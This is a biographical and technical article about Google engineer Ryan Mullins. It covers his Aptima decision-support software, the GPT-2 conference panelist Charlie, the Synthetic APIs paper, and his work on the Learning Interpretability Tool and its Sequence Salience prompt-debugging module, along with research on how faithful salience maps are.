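# Ryan Mullins: software engineer on interpretability and responsible AI tools at Google

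## Career before Google and the first work on language models

Ryan Mullins is a software engineer at Google who works on safety tools for Google's Gemma models and on the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), an open-source browser interface for examining how AI models behave. Before Google, Mullins built decision-support software at Aptima, a US company that works mainly on national security.

The later half of Mullins's career centers on language models. A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, which lets it write a response to a prompt, the text that a person or another program gives it. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, though IBM's *LLM APIs* also counts single letters and punctuation marks. Interpretability is the study of why a model produces the output it does. PAIR, short for People + AI Research, is the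 Google group that develops LIT.

DBLP's author page *Ryan Mullins*, part of an index of computer-science publications, covers papers from 2014 to 2024. Together with the papers themselves it gives this outline:

- **2014:** Mullins is one of five people on an Aptima team that enters a contest at a visual analytics conference.
- **2017 to 2019:** Mullins co-writes papers on recommendations for information analysts, on crowdsourcing and on planning for civil affairs.
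- **December 2019:** Charlie, an AI system that Mullins helped to develop at Aptima, takes part in a conference panel.
- **January 2020:** Mullins, Fouse and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, draw lessons from five years of building software for analysts and security teams.
- **January 2021:** Cummings, Mullins and colleagues (2021), in *Hello World! I am Charlie, an Artificially Intelligent Conference Panelist*, describe the panel. Mullins signs the paper from Aptima.
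- **January 2023:** Mullins and Terry (2023), in *Synthetic APIs*, study how language models write code for software they have never met.
- **Later in 2023:** Mullins publishes a study of machine-learning practitioners and interpretability with developers of LIT.

Mullins therefore moved to Google after the Charlie paper and most likely before the study with the LIT developers. No public source found so far gives a more precise date.

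An index can merge two people of the same name, but Mullins's GitHub profile supports the link between the Aptima papers and the Google ones. Mullins has pinned LIT there and states an interest in human-AI collaboration "in the areas of analysis, planning, and security", which fairly describes the Aptima work. The profile lists no employer, job title or degree, and no other public professional page with Mullins's education or Aptima job titles has turned up.

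### Software for analysts, planners and security teams

Several of the Aptima papers concern context-aware systems, which adjust what they offer to what the user is doing. Mullins was second author, after Adam Fouse, of a 2017 paper on delivering context-aware recommendations to information analysts. He was first author of a 2019 paper on civil affairs, the part of the military that works with civilian populations and authorities. Its title describes a visual tool for mission planning that uses ensemble learning, which combines the predictions of several models. In 2020 Mullins, Ben Nargi and Fouse wrote about how people in security operations centres, the teams that defend an organisation's computer network, keep track of what is going on.

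*Practice Makes Perfect* gives the clearest account of the reasoning behind these systems. Mullins and colleagues had worked with users in three organisations and built three prototypes, and they learned something about design from each prototype.

The first prototype helped analysts who face more text, images and video than they can review. An analyst's needs can change from one minute to the next, with a new document or a new request from a customer, so the team had the software track the analyst's work. Netflix and Amazon solve a similar problem by comparing users' past choices, which assumes that a person's preferences stay the same. The team stored the record of the work in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relationships between them. Its four layers represent the actors (people or machines), the content, the mission, and the activity that connects the other three. When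 an analyst copies a passage from a report, the software adds an activity to the graph, with its start and end times and links to the analyst, the task, the source and the new snippet.

In Mullins and colleagues' design, the interface records each action as it happens in terms of who did what to which item, for instance that an analyst rated the credibility of a snippet. They rejected the simpler method of recording mouse clicks and keystrokes, which many earlier systems used, because someone then has to work out what the clicks meant.

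The second prototype served the head of a security operations centre, who needs to know whether the teams, their tasks and the network are in good order. Raw network traffic arrives too fast to copy into one central graph, so the software has to process it where it is and return only summaries. The lesson was to spread the data over several specialised databases and use the knowledge graph to record where everything is and how to reach it.

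For the third, a team of analysts marked up live video with help from image-recognition software, and some requests had to be met within minutes. Plain timestamps were not enough, so the researchers added labels for relative time. With these, the system could tell that an analyst had finished a product one hour and two minutes into the mission, or how long ago something similar had last happened. The researchers also proposed treating messages between team members as activity in the graph, since people often change their priorities by talking to each other.

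These lessons come from designing prototypes in connection with three contracts from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They draw on interviews, usability sessions and walk-throughs, with at least two researchers taking notes each time. Mullins and colleagues state that they did not measure whether any of this improved a team's performance, and they offer no metrics for doing so.

The paper also anticipates Mullins's later work on interpretability. It lists trust as one of two problems to tackle next, notes the criticism that much recent AI relies on opaque methods such as deep learning, and states a plan to add "explainable methods" to the systems.

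### Charlie, the AI panelist

Charlie was the first documented project in which Mullins worked with a modern language model, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. People had already used GPT-2 to write passable stories and poems, but Cummings and colleagues believed nobody had yet shown that such a model could keep up with a live discussion. They picked a panel on "AI-empowered learning" at I/ITSEC, a large US conference on military and industrial simulation and training. A panel suited GPT-2, which could not be relied on for facts, because panelists are allowed to speculate.

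The team fine-tuned GPT-2 to sound like someone from the field by continuing its training on a smaller, specialised collection of text: 3,121 abstracts from 30 years of I/ITSEC papers, about 5.6 megabytes. An abstract gives an overview without the technical detail, much as a panelist would. They deleted everything in parentheses to remove citations. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2, the largest with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and left the 1.5-billion-parameter version as OpenAI had released it.

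During the panel, the prompt was the discussion so far, written as a script with each turn labeled as the host's or the panelist's. A language model continues whatever text it gets, so the labels made a new remark from the panelist the likely continuation. Without them, the model might have carried on the last speaker's sentence, and an operator would have had to type the start of each reply. The model picked tokens at random, according to the probabilities it had computed, until it reached the end of a sentence. A filter removed swear words, as well as phrases that belong in print, such as "in this paper".

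The session ran for 95 minutes before more than 300 people. The models produced 2,098 responses to 268 prompts. Human operators selected 42 of the responses (2 per cent) as potentially useful and assembled them into 10 utterances.

The unmodified GPT-2 produced 23 of the 42, and the fine-tuned model produced 19. Both produced a mixture of general remarks and insights about AI and training, although the team had expected general remarks from the unmodified model and insights from the fine-tuned one. This makes it hard to tell what the fine-tuning achieved, particularly as the unmodified model was about twice the size of the largest fine-tuned one. One answer, on how to build trust in AI, has four sentences from each model. The sentence "Just get over the fear of machines taking over" came from the model trained on conference abstracts.

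On stage, Charlie was a 32-inch screen mounted on a chair in the row of panelists, and its voice ran through the same sound system as theirs. The team tried four designs for the screen, which had to show what was going on during long silences to make them easier to sit through. Coloured borders around a white screen were hard to read from a distance. Videos of a person's hand gestures were clear enough, but reviewers objected that the audience would think Charlie was human. A rotating ellipse avoided that problem but was also too subtle from a distance. The final version used a circle whose size, colour and border changed with four states.

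| State | What the audience saw | Total time | Average spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle (listening) | A small, pale blue circle | 61 minutes | not given |
| Thinking (preparing a statement) | A larger circle with a border chasing its own tail | 18 minutes | 106 seconds |
| Interjection (ready to speak) | A yellow circle with a complete border | 11 minutes | 112 seconds |
| Speaking | A large, strongly coloured circle that changed size | 5 minutes | 32 seconds |

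People controlled all the states that make Charlie look like a panelist who listens, ponders and raises a hand. The team had no access to the room's sound desk and too little internet bandwidth for automatic transcription, so someone had to type what the other panelists said. Someone also had to choose from candidate sentences, eight at a time, and switch the display between states. In rehearsals, one operator could not do all this without unacceptable delays, so the team split the job between two. One typed the conversation into the history. The other fetched, judged and saved candidate sentences, and told the first when to stop typing so that they could change the state. If a sentence worked on its own, they loaded it and signalled an interjection. Otherwise they built an answer sentence by sentence, and each click on a sentence prompted the models for new ones to follow it.

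Cummings and colleagues call Charlie "human-augmented" and list the need for operators as a significant limitation. If anything, the term understates the operators' role, since GPT-2 wrote single sentences and people decided which of them anyone would hear, in what order, and when. Cummings and colleagues describe Charlie's turn-taking, which resembled that of human panelists, as essential for its acceptance, but the operators controlled it. Automatic transcription was easier to fix, and the team had dealt with the technical side of it by the time they published. They had no solution for choosing a relevant response, deciding which model to use at a given moment, or reading the non-verbal cues that tell a panelist when to speak.

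There is also little evidence of how the panel received Charlie. On Aptima's podcast, MINDWORKS, the company's chief of AI, Nathan Schurr, recalled that the others accepted Charlie as one more participant. The moderator, Daniel Serfaty, said the four human panelists sat with it quite naturally. But Serfaty hosts the podcast and had rehearsed with Charlie, and the human panelists had already met it at a dry run. The paper includes no audience ratings.

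Mullins's part in Charlie is unclear. He is the second of the paper's four authors, and the paper does not specify their individual contributions. The podcast introduces Schurr, Patrick Cummings and Deirdre Kelliher as the team's leaders and Cummings as the system's key architect. Mullins is not among the guests. He may have worked on the stage display and the operators' screens, but this is a guess based on their similarity to his other work at Aptima.

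### Synthetic APIs

In the next paper, the language model writes code instead of conversation. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands through which one program uses another. For example, a weather service's API might have a command that takes the name of a city and returns a forecast. A language model can often write code for a popular API because its training text contained many examples. Mullins and Terry asked how well a model can write code for a new API that was not in its training data, and whether the API's design makes a difference.

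Mullins and Terry report three findings. The first is that code examples in the training data "seem" to help a model use an API later, when it is answering a prompt. The second is that the most common failure is hallucination, where the model makes something up, such as a command that the API does not have. An invention may pass unnoticed in conversation, but in code it makes the program work badly or not at all, as Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* explains. The third is that the design of both the API and the prompt affects the result. The paper's abstract gives no figures for these findings.

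Mullins and Terry then propose the Synthetic API, which they define as "an API designed to be used by LLMs instead of by humans" (LLMs are large language models). Programmers usually design an API for other programmers, who can read the manual, try a command and remember what went wrong. A model in 2023 relied far more on its training data. If the first finding holds, a model should be less likely to make things up when an API looks like familiar code. Mullins and Terry hoped that such interfaces would make it faster to build tools that people can operate in ordinary language.

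A few months later, *Gorilla* (2023), a project to train and test models on API calls, described a wave of work on the subject and attributed it to GPT-4 and to Toolformer, a model trained to call outside tools. Hallucination remained a problem for some time. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2025) found that only 38.58 per cent of calls to rarely used APIs by OpenAI's GPT-4o were valid, rising to 47.94 per cent when the model was also given the documentation. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o. The GPT-4o result fits what Mullins and Terry had suspected about training examples, since the errors involved APIs that seldom appear in public code.

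One way to deal with the problem is to adapt the model to the API, as *Gorilla* did. Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues at Apple take this further in *Environment-free Synthetic Data Generation for API-Calling Agents*. They generate training examples from an API's specification alone, using a language model to simulate the software that would normally answer the calls.

Mullins and Terry proposed fitting the API to the model, and others have done similar work. Zapier, which connects business applications, built an interface whose only required parameter, "instructions", takes ordinary language, as its co-founder Bryan Helmig explained in Y Combinator's *Building APIs for AI*. Zapier meant the interface for people as well as models, so it only partly meets Mullins and Terry's definition. The network services company Akamai describes wrapping existing APIs in plain-language descriptions that serve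 as a manual for the model. The 2024 paper *Synthetic Programming Elicitation* applies a similar idea to programming languages missing from the training data, proposing an intermediate language that the model can handle better. These similarities do not show that any of the developers took the idea from Mullins and Terry's paper.

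## The Learning Interpretability Tool and the people who use it

When the Synthetic APIs paper came out in January 2023, Mullins had already been working on LIT for at least a year. People find it hard to trust a model when they cannot see how it reached its answer, a problem that the Aptima team had left for later and that LIT tries to address. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) starts from three questions: why a model made a prediction, when it performs poorly, and what happens after a controlled change to the input. Other tools covered parts of this work, but switching between them or adapting a method from research code could take days, so LIT puts the parts in one browser window.

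### How LIT works

LIT's Python server holds the models and datasets and runs the calculations, and a web page shows the results. To add a model, a developer writes a wrapper, a short piece of Python that passes examples to the model and returns its predictions. The model can run on the same machine or a remote one, and LIT works with most of the common machine-learning libraries.

The wrapper also describes the model's inputs and outputs in what Tenney and colleagues call a "spec". For a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the input spec lists two pieces of text, and the output spec lists a probability for each possible label. The spec determines what the other components can do. The one that calculates accuracy uses it to find the label probabilities, then compares them with the correct labels in the dataset. The interface shows a map of embeddings, the lists of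 numbers a model uses to represent text, only if the model supplies them. Developers can therefore add a new kind of model without rewriting the interface.

Each panel on the web page, called a module, has one function, such as listing the examples, editing one of them or showing accuracy. The modules share the user's selection, so if the user selects a cluster on the embedding map, the accuracy table recalculates for those examples alone. The user can also compare two models side by side, or one model's results on two examples.

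Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that this design has drawbacks. The 2020 interface could handle only about 10,000 examples at once, far fewer than offline tools can. Because LIT has to work with any model, methods that access a model's internals take more code than they would in a tool made for a single library.

Suppose a user wants to know why a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative, gets a film review wrong. In the confusion matrix, a grid that compares the model's labels with the correct ones, the user can select all the negative reviews that the model called positive. The user then picks one and opens the salience map, which colours each word by its input salience, an estimate of how much the word influenced the output. Wexler and Tenney (2020), in *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, show a misclassified review in which "laughable" seems to have pushed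 the score towards positive. The model may have learned to connect laughter with praise for comedies, but the map cannot confirm that. The user can then replace the word in the editor and see whether the label changes.

Tenney and colleagues ran such a test on a different sentence. They searched their film reviews for the word "not" and found 56 reviews, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. To see whether it really handled negation, they took the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The salience map marked "not" and "ultimate" as important. Consistent with the map, removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive.

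The edits are necessary because salience methods can disagree. PAIR's tutorial *Salience Maps for Text* covers four. Three use gradients, which measure how much the prediction would move if the numbers representing a token changed slightly. Gradients can fall to zero when the model's response to a token has levelled off, so an important token may look irrelevant. Integrated gradients, one of the three, reduces this problem by averaging gradients over many steps between a blank input and the real one, but it takes longer. The fourth, LIME, needs only the model's predictions. It removes or masks words, collects the new predictions, fits a linear model to them and uses that model's weights as the scores. LIME is slow and gives noisy results on long texts.

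One of the tutorial's examples is a negative review of an actress's performance. Two of the gradient methods gave "actress" and "her" noticeable weight in favour of the negative label, while LIME gave them a small score in the other direction. A user who saw only the gradient scores might suspect the model of sexism. But changing the words to "actor" and "his" did not change the label and barely changed the model's confidence. PAIR concludes that gender did not drive the prediction for this review, and advises users to treat salience as a source of hypotheses.

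Finding wider patterns requires a whole dataset. Tenney and colleagues loaded into the tool a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and looked at its results on sentences about occupations in which fewer than a quarter of workers are women. When the pronoun referred to the worker, the model was right 83 per cent of the time for male pronouns and 37.5 per cent of the time for female ones.

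They also used LIT on a model that writes text. One of the model's news summaries contained the garbled claim that the cricketer Alastair Cook had lost the captaincy to a "former captain". They retrieved the 25 most similar training examples, which contained "captain" 34 times and "former" 16 times. The model had probably picked up the phrase from its training data, although word counts can't prove it.

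### Who built LIT, and what Mullins contributed

As far as the public record shows, Mullins did not take part in the original design. Ian Tenney and James Wexler, who contributed equally, wrote the 2020 paper with nine colleagues at Google Research, including Mahima Pushkarna, Carey Radebaugh and Ann Yuan. Wexler and Tenney's announcement for Google that November names further contributors but not Mullins, who still gave Aptima as his affiliation in January 2021.

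Wexler was a software developer at Google Research when LIT came out, and had been first author of the paper about the What-If Tool, an earlier project that let people probe simpler models in a similar way. Tenney was then a software engineer at Google Research, and is now, according to Tenney's personal website, a staff research scientist on the PAIR team at Google DeepMind and a co-creator of LIT.

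The earliest dated record of Mullins's work on the tool is *LIT Release v0.4.1* (Mullins, 2021), an announcement sent to the tool's mailing list on 21 December 2021. It describes consistent colours across the interface and a set of bug fixes. Mullins was probably a Google employee by then and, if so, probably moved from Aptima during 2021.

PAIR's *Releases* describes what changed in each later version, and its mailing list, *lit-annoucements*, shows who announced some of them to users. Mullins's GitHub account published *LIT version 0.4.1*, *v0.5* (2022) and *v1.3*, according to their release pages.

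| Version | Date | Main changes | Mullins's documented part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | November 2021 | Early support for tables and images | None; Wexler announced it |
| 0.4.1 | December 2021 | Consistent colours, bug fixes | Published and announced it |
| 0.5 | December 2022 | "Language" in the name became "Learning"; room for up to 100,000 examples | Published it |
| 1.0 | September 2023 | New layout; users can load models and data from the interface | None; Tenney announced it |
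| 1.1 | February 2024 | Sequence Salience, for long prompts | PAIR thanks Mullins, Tenney, Bin Du and Cibi Arjun |
| 1.3 | October 2024 | Easier use on Google Cloud | Published it |

The person who publishes a release did not necessarily write its contents. Of these releases, only version 1.1 has notes that thank Mullins by name, and the credit for Sequence Salience is shared.

The repository's history suggests that Mullins did a much larger share of the work. Ecosyste.ms' *PAIR-code/lit committers* lists 39 people or accounts with about 1,470 commits, which are saved changes to the code. Mullins made 350 of them, or 24 per cent, followed by Tenney with 307 and Wexler with 202. But a commit can be anything from a corrected typo to a new module, and the count leaves out design and research. Pushkarna, Radebaugh and Yuan, who helped to create LIT, have no commits under their names. Mullins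 can fairly be called the most frequent contributor to LIT's public code, but not its creator.

LIT appears to be dormant in 2026. The latest version in its package index entry, Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), dates from 20 December 2024. Ecosyste.ms counts no commits in the past year, though it may miss some changes because contributors work on a separate development branch. The project's front page, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, still describes it as "under active development by a small team", which no longer fits the other evidence. The code remains free to download and use.

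### Why experienced practitioners still need help

A tool like LIT is of little use if its intended users don't adopt it or misread its output. In *From Discovery to Adoption*, Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues (2023) studied how machine-learning practitioners find interpretability methods and bring them into their work. Narges Ashtari was the first author and Mullins the second, followed by Crystal Qian, Wexler, Tenney and Pushkarna. Five of the six had worked on LIT.

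The research had two stages. The first was a qualitative study of 18 practitioners who worked with text data at "a large technology company", probably Google. In the second, seven practitioners responded to early design probes, which are rough versions of an idea that researchers show to people to learn what they need. The practitioners had varied tasks, but Ashtari and colleagues found that they ran into nearly identical difficulties, which had three sources:

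- **Framing the problem.** Someone has to turn a vague worry into a question that a method can answer. A complaint that a classifier "doesn't get sarcasm", for example, says nothing about which examples to examine or what to compare them with.
- **The social side of investigations.** People look into a model's behaviour together, so a result has to make sense to colleagues as well as to the person who produced it.
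- **Non-standard practices across teams.** Projects bring together people from different functions who do not share one way of analysing a model, which makes it harder to reuse a method that worked elsewhere.

An interface like LIT can help with some of this. Its linked modules let users test a question more quickly, but users still have to come up with the question, and two teams may still disagree on a procedure.

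With 18 people from one company, the study can show that these obstacles exist but not how common they are. A large technology company also has in-house tools and specialists that a small firm may lack. Evidence from outside the company supports at least the social finding. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), which had no authors from the LIT team, studied industry practitioners three years earlier and also found that interpretability work often involves cooperation between people in different roles.

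Ashtari and colleagues conclude from the second stage that people who call themselves experts are "perpetual intermediates", who can benefit from regular teaching about interpretability methods whatever their experience. Alan Cooper's interaction design handbook *About Face*, which the paper cites, uses the phrase for users who soon stop being beginners but never become experts. Such practitioners may still be good at their jobs. Someone may know a model thoroughly and be unsure what a negative LIME score means, particularly if they haven't seen one for months.

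Software often comes with a tutorial for newcomers and then leaves experienced users alone. If the claim is right, that is a mistake for interpretability tools. Ashtari and colleagues want the teaching to be "regular, responsive, and in-situ", meaning that it should keep coming, react to what the user is doing and appear where the work happens. They cite earlier research on how people learn complicated software, including a paper called *Why Don't People Read the Manual?*

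LIT's salience tutorial includes a flow chart for choosing a method and a warning that people trust salience scores too much or misuse methods they believe they know. Perpetual intermediates need this guidance, but it is on a separate web page that takes 15 minutes to read. A design based on the study might put the warning beside the menu where the user picks a method, and show it when the chosen method suits the model poorly. In its notes for the releases after July 2023, PAIR mentions new tutorials and documentation but no lessons of this kind inside the interface.

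The idea also resembles Mullins's work at Aptima, where the software adjusted its recommendations to what an analyst was doing. *From Discovery to Adoption* cites Mullins's 2017 paper with Fouse on those recommendations, along with several studies of intelligence analysts. Mullins is the most likely source of these references, although there is no public record of which author contributed which idea.

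Seven people and a set of early probes are weak evidence for a general claim about experts. The authors also had a stake in the answer, since they propose a remedy that tool makers can build. But tool makers gain little from reporting that much of the difficulty lies in how teams work together.

A later study from outside the LIT team, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), suggests that teaching solves only part of the problem. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich and the software company SAP, interviewed industry practitioners about why they use explanation methods for text models, which ones they use and how satisfied they are, and compared the answers with those of academic researchers. They report low satisfaction with the methods, gaps in how people understand the basic concepts, and difficulty judging whether an explanation is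 good.

The two studies partly agree. Dhaini and colleagues call for clear definitions and user-centered frameworks, which would help with the difficulty in framing problems that Ashtari and colleagues found. Both studies are qualitative and deal with text models, so they don't show how widespread the difficulties are or whether they are the same for images. The studies differ on how much the methods are to blame. Ashtari and colleagues emphasize learning, which assumes that the methods are worth learning. If practitioners are dissatisfied because the explanations are poor, or because nobody can tell good ones from bad, better lessons will not be enough to get them to use the methods.

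## Sequence Salience: finding which part of a prompt shaped an answer

LIT's early salience maps mostly explained a single label for a short text. Developers who build on a language model usually have a harder problem. They need to find out why one sentence in a longer response is wrong, and the prompt may run to thousands of tokens. In *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) describe the LIT module they built to find which part of the prompt that sentence depends on. Google had released the module in February 2024 alongside the first Gemma models. When the paper appeared in April, Tenney reported that the module also worked with Mistral and Llama 2, two other open-weight model families.

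The paper lists Tenney and Mullins as equal contributors and doesn't specify what each of them did. The next two authors, Bin Du and Shree Pandya, were at Google Cloud, and Minsuk Kahng and Lucas Dixon were at Google Research. According to Google Research's *Lucas Dixon*, Dixon is now a director of research at Google DeepMind and previously co-led PAIR and was chief scientist at Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online threats. The other co-lead of PAIR was Michael Terry, Mullins's co-author on Synthetic APIs. Terry and Dixon both signed *Responsible AI at Google Research* (2023).

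### From a response to a heatmap

The calculation has five steps:

1. The model generates a response to the prompt. Users can also type in a response they would have preferred, to see which parts of the prompt bear on it.
2. The user selects the target tokens, which are the part of the response to explain.
3. The software runs the prompt and the response through the model again and calculates the loss on the target tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, added up over the targets. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.05 adds about 3.
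4. For every earlier token, the software calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's embedding. The gradient has one number for each number in the embedding.
5. A formula turns each gradient into one score, and the interface colours the text accordingly.

The third step keeps the response fixed, because generating a new one could change the tokens being explained. The earlier part of the response also gets scores, since the model generates each token based on the ones before it.

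Sequence Salience offers two formulas for the last step. GradNorm L2 is the length of the gradient, calculated by squaring its numbers, adding the squares and taking the square root of the total. Grad · Input is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, calculated by multiplying each number in one by its counterpart in the other and adding the results.

Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of the usual thousands, and a token had the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (0.3, −0.4). Its GradNorm L2 would be √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and its Grad · Input would be 0.3 × 2 + (−0.4) × 1 = 0.2. A second token with the same gradient but the embedding (4, 3) would also have a GradNorm L2 of 0.5, but its Grad · Input would be 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The GradNorm L2 map would colour the two tokens equally, while the Grad · Input map would leave the second one blank.

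GradNorm L2 measures how fast the loss changes when the embedding moves in the direction that changes it most. It is never negative, so it can't show whether a token makes the response more or less likely. Grad · Input estimates how far the loss would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, so a score of 0.2 means that the token makes the response slightly less likely. But this estimate extrapolates from a tiny change in the embedding to its complete removal, and it can be badly wrong in a model with many layers.

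Tenney and colleagues chose these formulas largely for speed, because one run of the model is enough to score the whole prompt. Integrated gradients is slower, which would frustrate someone who wants to edit a prompt and see the result at once. Tenney's team also cites earlier tests by Bastings and colleagues, who found that the best method depends on the model and the task but recommended GradNorm L2 as a default.

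### Adding up tokens into sentences

A heatmap over thousands of word fragments, or tokens, is hard to read, so the tool can group them into words, sentences, lines, paragraphs or segments the user defines. It adds up the token scores in each segment and rescales the colours.

Summing the token scores favours long segments. If a prompt has a 40-token sentence of background in which each token scores 0.02, and a three-token instruction in which each token scores 0.2, the background totals 0.8 and the instruction 0.6. The background gets the darker colour, although each of its tokens has a tenth of the influence of an instruction token. Averaging would reverse the order, but it would hide influence that is spread over a long passage. Long segments also stand out more because they cover more of the screen.

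Tenney and colleagues acknowledge both effects. In their own trials, which they describe as anecdotal, punctuation and common short words did not get high scores, and the important segments were still easy to spot. These results are reassuring about short segments that don't matter, but they don't rule out the case above, where a long passage outscores a short instruction that does matter. Users can check for this by viewing the scores of individual tokens.

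Researchers also have not settled how to choose the segments. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among the parts of the input, calls attribution for large language models "largely an open problem", partly because the right unit might be a token, a longer span or a whole document.

### The quiche and the maths problem

The paper's main example is a prompt for an app that recommends dishes. The prompt contains three worked examples for the model to imitate, a technique called few-shot prompting. Each example gives a diner's likes and dislikes, a dish, an analysis and a recommendation. The second example recommends onion soup to a diner who dislikes onions, saying "You have to try it," even though its analysis mentions the onions.

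The developer tests the prompt on a diner who likes cheese, can't eat eggs and is considering a quiche Lorraine. Gemma correctly describes the dish as a tart with cheese and eggs, then recommends it anyway: "You might not like it, but it's worth trying." The developer selects this sentence and views the salience map at the sentence level. The analysis of the onion soup is deep purple, indicating a high score. The next line gives the wrong recommendation, apparently because of a copy-and-paste error, so the developer corrects it and runs the test again.

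The map drew attention to the line before the faulty one, and a person then noticed the mistake. The prompt had only three examples, so careful proofreading would have worked as well. The tool would be more valuable in a prompt with fifty. The paper doesn't print the response to the corrected prompt, which would be the best evidence that the onion soup example caused the bad advice.

The developer next adds two principles to the prompt, including one about being clear on whether a dish suits someone with a dietary restriction. The recommendation changes, as intended, to "Not suitable for you". On the map, that principle and the model's own analysis have equally high scores.

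The arithmetic case used a problem from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, in a version that breaks each solution into questions and answers. Gemma picked the right numbers but got the calculation wrong. The salience map was spread almost evenly across all the earlier answers. The developer suspected GSM8K's calculation annotations, which repeat each sum in a special notation, and removed them. In a side-by-side view, the new map was much more concentrated on the numbers that the calculation needed, but the model still gave a wrong answer.

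Tenney and colleagues conclude that removing the annotations focused the model, and that it may need a calculator or a similar tool. The need for a tool is plausible for the small models they used, which had about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The claim about focus rests on the salience map alone. If the answer is wrong both before and after the change, the model's behaviour doesn't confirm that it was using the numbers any better. A token can also strongly influence a calculation that goes wrong, so a tidy map isn't evidence that the model did the arithmetic correctly.

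### How far to trust the map

Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that most salience methods "do not causally predict model behavior" but say they are still useful heuristics for finding what is likely to matter. They cite the 2023 practitioner study, in which people could make sense of salience results while working on a task. But people can also make sense of a misleading salience map, so this finding doesn't show that the maps are accurate. The paper has case studies but no controlled trial. Such a trial might give developers faulty prompts and compare how quickly they find the fault with a real map, a random map and no map.

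Researchers call an attribution faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tests this by whether the attribution scores predict what happens when someone changes the input. Gradient methods fail this test because they measure the effect of a tiny change, while a person editing a prompt removes whole words. Methods that do remove words give the model broken text unlike anything in its training, so its output may reveal little about how it handles normal text.

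Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of the quiche case in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* They wrote few-shot prompts in which a single example determines the answer. For instance, if two letters become four, the rule might be to add two letters or to double them. An example in which three letters become five shows that the rule is to add two. They then added up the token scores for each example, as Sequence Salience does for segments, and checked whether the decisive example scored highest.

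Ye and colleagues' gradient norm, a close relative of GradNorm L2, often beat more elaborate methods, including integrated gradients. Multiplying by the embedding did not improve the results. The gradient methods did as well or better as the number of examples rose from 10 to 100, which is encouraging for long prompts. But they tended to do worse on larger models, and every method did poorly on three of the six tasks. Ye and colleagues also excluded the cases in which the model answered wrongly, which are the ones a developer wants to debug.

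Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, included a comparison with random tokens, which many earlier tests lacked. They kept the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores, deleted the rest and measured how much of the model's original prediction survived, then did the same with random tokens. Across seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the top-scoring tokens preserved less of the prediction than random ones more than half the time in 18 of 56 English set-ups. Of those 18, 14 used gradient scores, which is half of all the gradient set-ups. In the bad cases, the highest scores often went to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

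Most of the models did better on long film reviews than on single sentences. For Qwen 2.5, the gradient scores beat random tokens 91 per cent of the time on the reviews and 55 per cent on the sentences. This is encouraging for a tool meant for long prompts, although the models had to produce a label in these tasks, not a paragraph of advice.

Two of Basu and Chakraborty's other findings are more of a problem for Sequence Salience. In three models, they found no correlation between how faithful an explanation was and how well it matched the words that people had marked as important. A developer therefore has little reason to trust a map just because it looks sensible. Faithfulness results also depend on the test, so a poor result on one test is not conclusive. For one Llama model, explanations from attention weights (which control how much each token draws on the others) beat random tokens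 86 per cent of the time when the researchers deleted the remaining words, but only 43 per cent when they replaced them.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared methods on Llama and Mistral models, and included tasks with free-form answers. No method dominated when the test measured how well the top-scoring words preserve the model's output, but Grad · Input was the only one in the top three for both models. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. The methods may be better at separating relevant from irrelevant passages than at picking out the few words that matter most, which would suit a map of sentences better than a map of tokens.

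The best evidence for the "useful heuristics" claim comes from failures on real benchmarks. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a modified form of Grad · Input to explain why a model preferred a wrong token to one that would have led it back towards a correct answer. On tests of instruction-following, coding and software tool use, they could identify a likely cause from the input map alone in most of the cases they analysed. On average, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to turn the model away from the error. They suggest that developers use such maps to decide which words of a prompt to rewrite, which is what Sequence Salience is for.

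Their maths results resemble the GSM8K case. They couldn't explain a large share of the errors, even after tracing influence through the model's layers. In one of these errors, a small model continuing the decimal 1.4 chose 0 instead of 1. The error probably lies in the model's internal calculation, which a map of the prompt can't show.

In the failures that were explained, the most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant token, such as "commas" in an instruction not to use any. Such tokens have little or no colour on a heatmap, so users may need to look as hard for pale instructions as for the dark segments highlighted in the onion soup example.

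Tan and colleagues' results somewhat overstate how well the method works. They analysed only the failures that had a clear first error and a replacement that fixed it, about a fifth of the 926 they collected, and they judged the maps by hand. Their formula is also more refined than the two in Sequence Salience, so those two might do worse.

Salience measures direct influence, but a prompt can also work indirectly, by shaping an analysis that then shapes the recommendation. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces these chains through the model's output, and improved faithfulness on maths problems by an average of 16 per cent over direct scores. Sequence Salience users can do something similar by hand if they select the analysis next and look at what influenced it. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani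 and colleagues (2026) use probabilities instead of gradients. To score a token, they compare the probability of the response given the full prompt with its average probability across all possible choices for that token, weighted by how well each choice fits the context. If the response is four times as likely with the real token, the score is the logarithm of four, about 1.4.

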